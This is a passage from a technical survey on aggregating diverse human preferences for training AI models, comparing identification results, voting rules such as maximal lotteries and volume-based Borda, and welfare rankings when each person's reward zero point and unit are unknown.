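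In a test with 200 people simulated by a language model from summaries of real interviews, the sign estimator did better than the pooled fit even though the population wasn't symmetric. The estimator disagreed with the mean reward on about 8% of 43,834 pairs, compared with 12% for the pooled fit.

The table sets out what each result assumes.

| Result | Rewards | Answers | Population | Does one answer each identify the best mean? |
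|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, general case | Any | No mistakes | Any | No |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, special case | Any | No mistakes | Deviations from the mean are independent across options, with the same distribution | Yes |
| Shirali and colleagues | Any | Any continuous link | At least two types | No |
| Gölz and colleagues | Between 0 and 1 | Bradley-Terry, same noise for all | Any | No |
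| Ge and colleagues | Linear, weights of length 1, every direction available | No mistakes | Any smooth distribution of weights | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | Any | Bradley-Terry, same noise for all | Symmetric gaps | Yes |

In the special case of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the ordinary pooled fit already gives the right order. But that case requires independence across options, which is a strong assumption. Someone who likes one formal answer more than most people do will probably like other formal answers more too.

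### Asking the same question again

If each person answers the A-or-B question twice, with independent mistakes, the two answers match 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 74% of the time in the split one, so the developer can tell indifference from disagreement. But the answers also match 74% of the time in the mirror image of the split population, so the developer still can't tell which option has the higher mean. A third answer makes this possible, because 34% of people in the split population choose A all three times and 28% choose B all three times, and these figures are reversed in the mirror image.

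Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough in general. They make no assumption about how one person's rewards relate to another's, but they require bounded rewards and a known noise level that is the same for everyone. With p as the probability that a person chooses A, the person's gap in log odds is

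log(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p³ is the probability of choosing A three times in a row, which the developer can observe. This leads to a simple estimate based on how many identical answers a person gives before switching. A run of L answers for A scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, and a run of L answers for B scores the negative of that. Someone who answers A, A, B scores 1.5.

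Stopping after d answers cuts off the rest of the series, but the resulting error shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed is therefore proportional to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in mean reward between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. If we instead average each person's maximum-likelihood estimate, capped at the largest possible gap, the number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², because the cap biases strong preferences towards zero.

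The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on how strong preferences can be. In the split population, the average score is 0.02 after three answers, 0.24 after ten and about 0.8 after a hundred, compared with a true mean of 0.95. The sign is right from the third answer onwards, but a closer contest could need many more answers to get the sign right.

Most people don't need to answer that many questions. Aiyer and Shao also randomize how many questions each person answers and give more weight to the later terms, which fewer people reach. The average number of questions per person then stays constant however small Δ is. In one set of simulations, the average never exceeded 2.24, although a few people had to answer many more.

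The repeated answers must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably give it again, and the developer will mistake this for a strong preference. Existing data don't help much either. Aiyer and Shao mention a release of Chatbot Arena data with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, but an average of fewer than three votes per user doesn't show that anyone saw the same pair twice.

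### Linking different answers

A person's answers to different questions can also be informative if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit D(k) still applies when each person gives two or more answers, if the method rarely picks an option that loses to every other option by majority. Many standard voting rules meet this condition, including the Borda rule and maximal lotteries.

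Under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, two comparisons per person in randomly chosen directions identify the whole distribution of weights. The developer could then apply any welfare function. In the population with weights θ and −θ, a person's answers to two similar questions along θ always match, but their answers to two questions at right angles to each other may differ, so the developer can infer θ from the pattern of agreement. Ge and colleagues extend their results for several comparisons per person to noisy answers, including those that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

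Even when the distribution is identified, it can be hard to estimate. To estimate the average squares and products of people's weights, the developer needs a number of people roughly proportional to the number of features. For the average cubes and triple products, the number of people that is enough to guarantee a good estimate grows with the eleventh power of the number of features if each person answers two comparisons, but only with the square if each answers three. Calculating Nash welfare requires many such averages. If the highest reward is 100 times the lowest, an approximation that uses averages up to the tenth power could still be off by about 11%. Nash welfare also requires positive rewards, so the developer has to know where zero is on the reward scale.

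According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and co-authors reach a similar conclusion for linear rewards with Bradley-Terry noise. One comparison per person can't support an egalitarian choice, but two per person can identify the distribution of types under mild conditions. Chidambaram and co-authors argue for "ternary preferences", which involve three responses. A person who ranks three responses gives several linked comparisons at once.

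Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who knows everyone's type and gets an answer from each type on every pair. The developer can then recover the sum of the gaps from the unanimous answers alone. In the running example, Ann picks A 88% of the time and Bob 18%, so both pick A 16% of the time and both pick B 10% of the time. The log odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are 0.5, which is the sum of Ann's gap of 2 and Bob's gap of −1.5. This works in general because the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are the product of the types' odds, so the log of those odds is the sum of the types' log odds.

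Using only unanimous answers lets the developer train a policy directly, without fitting rewards first, but it discards every answer on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of direct training must discard those answers when there are more than three types. Fitting a reward for each type and then averaging the rewards avoids this loss. In their experiment with three simulated types, a reward model trained on unanimous answers matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on pooled answers.

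### Graded answers, three-way choices, response times and lotteries

A graded comparison asks whether one response is much better than another. In a population with weights θ and −θ, half the people will say yes about a pair that differs along θ, and nobody will about a pair whose difference is at right angles to θ. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, for almost every threshold that "much better" could stand for. The proof still assumes that weights have unit length and that people make no mistakes, and it requires everyone to use the same threshold. In a real survey, people may mean different things by "much better". Ge and colleagues give no guarantee about how many people the method needs, because it becomes unreliable near certain thresholds.

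Asking people to choose the best of three responses reveals which preferences go together. Suppose half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But when people pick the best of three, nobody in the polarised population picks B, while a third of people would if all six rankings were equally common. *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors, describes a model of correlated noise that pairwise choices can't identify. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything in that model under suitable conditions.

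Response times could distinguish the three populations described at the start of this section, even if each person answers only once. If people decide faster when the gap between their rewards for A and B is larger, A's supporters will be quicker than B's in the split population and slower in its mirror image. In the indifferent population, both groups will take equally long. This works only if speed depends on the gap in the same way for everyone. If A's supporters read faster, for example, the indifferent population would look like the split one.

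Choices between lotteries measure the distances between one person's rewards without any assumed link function. Ann gets 4 from A, 2 from B and 0 from C, so she should be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Bob should be indifferent between A for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability 0.4 and C otherwise. These probabilities show where each person's middle option lies between the other two, as long as people maximise expected reward and understand the odds. But tripling all of Bob's rewards, or adding 4 to each, would leave his answer at 0.4.

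The table shows which questions could help to fix the zero point or the unit, as opposed to relying on an assumption about them.

| Question | What it can reveal | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different comparisons | How feature weights vary across people | No | No, it relies on weights of equal length |
| Graded comparison | The same, from one answer | No | Yes, if "much better" means the same gap to everyone |
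| Repeated comparison | Mean gaps | No | No, it relies on equal noise |
| Ranking or best of three | Which preferences go together | No | No |
| Response time | Which gaps are larger | No | Yes, if everyone's speed depends on the gap in the same way |
| Choice between lotteries | Ratios of one person's gaps | No | No |

None of these questions fixes the zero point, because each compares options with one another. Aiyer and Shao set everyone's reward for a reference option to 0, and Aouad and colleagues assume an outside option worth 0 to everybody. Asking people to compare responses with getting no answer would align Ann's zero with Bob's only if they were equally well off without an answer.

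## Decision rules that need less than a full reward for each person

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's reward, and they determine its unit only under an added assumption. A developer who has no good way to set the zero point and unit can look for a rule that doesn't use them. Most such rules come from voting theory. They still need some information from each person, and most also require the developer to make a choice.

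### Voting over policies

Shifting Ann's rewards or changing their unit never changes which of two policies she prefers. Alamdari and colleagues therefore treat policies as candidates in an election. A voting rule such as Borda counts how many candidates a person ranks below a given one. There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues instead measure the volume of policies ranked below it. With one prompt and three responses, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and all possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner. Ann's rank for a policy is the share of the triangle's area made up of policies she likes less. In a task with many steps, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape in which each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each state.

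In the running example, A gives Ann 4 and Bob 1, B gives Ann 2 and Bob 2.5, and C gives both 0. The table shows the share of all policies that each person likes less than the listed one.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 1.40 |
| B | 50% | 100% | 1.50 |
| A 45% of the time, B 55% | 85% | 88% | 1.73 |
| A 48% of the time, B 52% | 86% | 86% | 1.73 |

The volume version of Borda maximises the sum, so it selects the third row. Max-quantile fairness maximises the lower of the two ranks, so it selects the fourth. Tripling Bob's rewards or adding 4 to them would not change any of these figures.

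The figures depend on where each person's middle response lies between the other two, so the rule needs preferences over lotteries, not just a ranking of the three responses. Bradley-Terry comparisons supply the distances between responses if one trusts the link function.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. No higher share can be guaranteed in general, because each person might like only one response, and a different one from everybody else. For a single prompt, choosing every response equally often achieves the 1/e guarantee. They point out that this policy can be very poor because it ignores everyone's preferences, so they search for the policy with the highest guaranteed share.

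They also adapt the proportional veto core, under which any x% of the people can veto x% of the policies. Their algorithm lets each person in turn remove an equal share of the volume. In the example, if Ann goes first, she removes the half she likes least, Bob then removes almost all of the rest, and the result is B. If Bob goes first, the result is A 91% of the time and B otherwise. Both results are in the core, so this idea of fairness rules out little when two people disagree.

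In a simulation, five people each cared about one of five warehouses, and an inspector could visit only one warehouse at a time. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random scale. The Gini index of inequality was 0.44 under the utilitarian rule and 0.02 under max-quantile fairness. They calculated the index after rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, but the utilitarian rule used the rewards without this rescaling. The result shows how much arbitrary units can distort the utilitarian rule's choices, but not whether voting beats a utilitarian rule that rescales rewards first, because the researchers didn't test one.

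### Is volume a hidden reference distribution?

Alamdari and colleagues explain that a policy's rank by volume is the probability of preferring it to a policy drawn uniformly at random. The meaning of "uniformly" depends on how the developer lists the options.

Suppose the list contains two identical copies of A. Random policies now choose A more often, so Ann finds more of them good and Bob finds more of them bad. Max-quantile fairness then chooses A 64% of the time instead of 48%, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the developer instead removes C, which nobody would choose, a policy that picks A with probability p ranks above a share p of all policies for Ann and 1 − p for Bob. Every mixture then has the same Borda sum, and max-quantile fairness picks each of the two remaining options half the time.

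This problem is worse for language models. With a million possible responses, a random policy spreads its probability so widely that its value is almost exactly the average over all responses, most of which are bad. Any sensible policy then ranks above nearly 100% of policies for everybody, so the rule has to compare people by differences too small to estimate. One could use the weights described earlier for near-duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that these also depend on a chosen reference space.

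### Maximal lotteries

Another rule needs only the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. Let M(x, y) be the share who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p for which

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y,

where the sum runs over x. A response drawn from the lottery is at least as likely to win as to lose against any rival. Machine-learning researchers also call this a von Neumann winner, because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the more popular option wins its margin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

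Suppose 40% of people rank three options A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so every option loses to another. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Its expected margin against A is zero, because it gains 0.3 × 0.20 from drawing C and loses 0.2 × 0.30 from drawing B. Its expected margins against B and C are also zero.

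If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. When half the population has Ann's rewards from the running example and half has Bob's, A beats both B and C by majority, so the lottery chooses A, as does utilitarian welfare. Zhong and colleagues note that the two rules always agree for one or two parties under the Bradley-Terry model. With two parties, the average choice probability is above one half exactly when the reward gaps add up to more than zero. With three parties, the rules can disagree. If the gaps are +5, −2 and −2, their sum is positive, so utilitarian welfare selects A, but A gets only 41% of the choices.

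Disagreements like this one raise the usual objection that maximal lotteries ignore how strong preferences are. Suppose 51% of people gain 0.01 from having A instead of B, 49% lose 1, and nobody makes mistakes. The lottery always chooses A, which lowers the mean reward by 0.48. Noise weakens the objection, because people with weak preferences often choose the option they like less. If a reward gap of 1 means log odds of 5 for choosing the preferred option, A gets only 26% of the choices and B wins. Strong preferences still have limited influence, since nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. A careless annotator also loses influence, as in the utilitarian sum of fitted rewards.

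This partial information about intensity makes a welfare guarantee possible. Without noise, even the best randomised voting rule can fall short of the optimal welfare by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Gölz and colleagues credit this result in part to Boutilier and co-authors. With Bradley-Terry noise, maximal lotteries achieve the distortion D(k) given earlier, however many options there are, where k is the log odds at the largest possible gap.

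The proof is short. For rewards between 0 and 1,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ k ( r(x)/4 − ℓ r(y) ), with ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k.

Here 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve σ, and ℓ is its average slope between a gap of zero and the largest gap. If we average the inequality over people, with x drawn from the lottery and y the option with the highest mean reward, the left side is at least 0. The lottery's mean reward is therefore at least 4ℓ = 1/D(k) times the highest mean reward. At k = 5, the lottery gets at least 39% of the highest mean reward.

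The argument requires only that the lottery at least tie with the best option. It therefore also works when both players must stay within a fixed KL distance of a starting policy, where the pooled Bradley-Terry fit can do exponentially badly. The lottery doesn't require a zero point or a unit, but its guarantee, like the other distortion bounds, does.

### Maximal lotteries from limited data

Zhong and colleagues give a cautious version for finite data. They average the parties' estimated margins for each pair of options, subtract a margin of error that is larger for pairs with few comparisons, and solve the resulting game separately for each prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rival beats the resulting lottery by an average margin of more than

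8 A log(4 M S A² / δ) √(C*/n),

where A is the number of options, M the number of parties, S the number of prompts and n the number of comparisons per party. C* measures coverage, and it is large if the data rarely include a pair that matters when the true lottery faces some rival.

The guarantee needs no reward function, so it covers people whose own preferences are cyclic. But the constants are large. With two parties, one prompt, three options compared equally often, a clear majority winner (so that C* = 3) and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible margin, only after about 91,000 comparisons per party, and it reaches 0.1 after about 9 million. The rate is more informative than these figures, and halving the bound takes four times the data. The method also treats every prompt and response separately, so it can't generalise to a response that nobody has compared.

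A second theorem limits how often the lottery chooses an option when every party likes some other option at least as much. The theorem assumes each party's preferences are consistent across options. Halving the limit takes 16 times as much data.

### Changes that everyone prefers

A developer can avoid trading one person's gains against another's by allowing only changes that everyone prefers. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing policy and each person's ranking of its outputs. A new policy stochastically dominates the old one for a person if it gives them at least as much expected reward under every reward function that fits their ranking. Moving probability from one output to another preserves dominance for everyone if everyone ranks the second output at least as high as the first.

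The rule doesn't depend on anyone's zero point, unit or distances between options, and the change raises any welfare function that increases with each person's value. But the rule gives no guidance where people disagree. If the starting policy chooses A, B and C equally often, all of C's probability can move to A or B, but any further change harms Ann or Bob. If ten people have unrelated tastes, the chance that they all agree about a given pair of options is about 0.2%.

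Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Both judges liked short routes, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The table shows improvements over the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

| Method | First judge | Second judge | Equal mixture of their rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
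| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance helped both judges, but self-play gained more on the equal mixture. A utilitarian would accept the second judge's small loss under self-play, but someone who thinks each judge is entitled to do at least as well as under the starting policy would not. That person would have to defend the starting policy as the right baseline.

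### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that chooses each option with probability close to the share of people who like it best. Anonymous comparisons limit what these shares can be but don't reveal them. If the options are A, B and C, everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to both B and C, so their share can't exceed A's lowest winning percentage against another option, which the paper calls u_A. The method gives each option a probability proportional to its u.

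In the three-option cycle, the lowest winning percentages are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the true shares exactly, whereas the maximal lottery gave 50%, 20% and 30%. The match isn't always exact. If half of people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every winning percentage is 50%, and the method chooses each option a third of the time, although nobody ranks B first.

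In general, each option gets at least its true share divided by the sum of the u's. A developer can check this guarantee by computing the sum from the data. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by answering dishonestly.

The method assumes that people never make mistakes, so it treats any mistakes as a minority opinion. If everyone prefers A to B but chooses A only 73% of the time, the policy will select B 27% of the time. The method also ignores everything below a person's first choice, so it can't identify a compromise. Proportionality isn't always desirable either. It seems fair for recommending films, but if a quarter of people prefer a false answer to a medical question, few would want the system to give that answer a quarter of the time.

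Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a majority winner, and Kim and colleagues add a parameter that controls the tradeoff. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its fair share and beat a random choice 60% of the time. Raising the parameter increased the win rate to 78%, but some people's favorite films then got no probability.

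### Partial welfare rankings and regret

A developer can also keep the welfare function but give up on ranking every pair of policies. One policy then ranks above another only if it has higher welfare for every reward profile in the identified set.

Economists have met this problem in tax policy. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, points out that the merits of a tax depend on how people trade income against leisure. The standard theory, that they want more of both, doesn't determine this trade-off. If preferences are only partly known, so is the welfare function, and the 2012 working paper concludes that it may therefore be impossible to rank policies. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, studies the same difficulty when the effects of a treatment are only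 partly known. How completely policies can be ranked depends on the identifying assumptions, which policies are feasible, and how much the planner cares about distribution.

The example of Ann and Bob shows how much this last factor matters. The utilitarian ranking is complete because it doesn't depend on where each person's zero is set. The other three rules stop ranking A and B once Bob's zero could be off relative to Ann's by the amounts found earlier, which are between 0.5 and 1. These amounts are smaller than the gains at stake, which are 2 for Ann from A and 1.5 for Bob from B.

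The developer still has to choose something. In a working-paper version, Kasy likens partial rankings to choice under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put probabilities on the possibilities. One response is pessimistic optimisation, which picks the option with the highest worst-case welfare. Another is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given profile is the welfare lost by choosing it instead of the best option for that profile.

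Pessimism and minimax regret can pick different options. Suppose the constant in each person's reward could be anything from −4 to 4, and the developer uses egalitarian welfare. The lowest possible welfare is −3 under A, when Bob's constant is −4, and −2 under B, when Ann's is −4, so pessimism picks B. The largest regret is 1.5 for A, when Bob is worst off under both options, and 2 for B, when Ann is worst off under both, so minimax regret picks A.

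Widening the range of constants wouldn't change either regret. With completely free zeros, the regrets are still 1.5 and 2, even though the worst case is minus infinity for both options and pessimism doesn't distinguish them. Since anyone might be the worst-off person, an option's largest regret is the most that any one person loses by not getting their favourite. Minimax regret therefore turns egalitarian welfare into a rule we can apply using comparisons, provided people share a unit. The unit matters because tripling Bob's rewards would raise the regret from A to 4.5, and B would then have the smaller regret.

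However, the new rule no longer ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, and its choice depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add an option that gives Ann 0 and Bob 4. Bob's loss under A rises to 3, the largest loss under B is still 2, and Ann's loss under the new option is 4. The rule now selects B instead of A, even though the added option is not chosen.

### Adding a convention or dropping cardinal welfare

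Zhong and colleagues mainly keep cardinal welfare by fixing a constant, while Alamdari and colleagues would avoid any rule that such a constant can affect. The best argument for avoiding these rules is that people usually don't notice the constant. A software default can decide whether Ann or Bob counts as worst off, and readers can't tell this from the phrase "egalitarian welfare".

Defenders of cardinal welfare can reply that the alternative rules rely on conventions too. The table shows how often each rule chooses A when half the population is like Ann and half like Bob, first with one copy of A on the list and then with two. People choose with Bradley-Terry noise, and for stochastic dominance the starting policy picks every listed option equally often.

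| Rule | A listed once | A listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Borda by volume | 45% | 65% |
| Max-quantile fairness | 48% | 64% |
| Proportional to u | 48% | 64% |
| Stochastic dominance, on average | 50% | 63% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 100% |

Only the maximal lottery is unaffected by the extra copy, but Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can affect it no matter how similar they are.

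The stronger reply is that each of these rules gives the same answer after we subtract 4 from all of Bob's rewards. That is an advantage if the 4 came from a software default. But if Bob really is that much worse off, perhaps because he has no doctor and Ann has a good one, the rules ignore what an egalitarian cares about.

A developer can't tell these two situations apart from comparisons alone, so Alamdari and colleagues are right about comparison data. A developer who drops cardinal welfare should also drop the claim to protect the worst off. To keep the claim, the developer needs evidence about levels from another source, but it doesn't have to be precise. In the example, egalitarian welfare favours B as long as Bob's zero is no more than 1 too low relative to Ann's, and people who know something about Ann and Bob's circumstances could argue about whether that is plausible.
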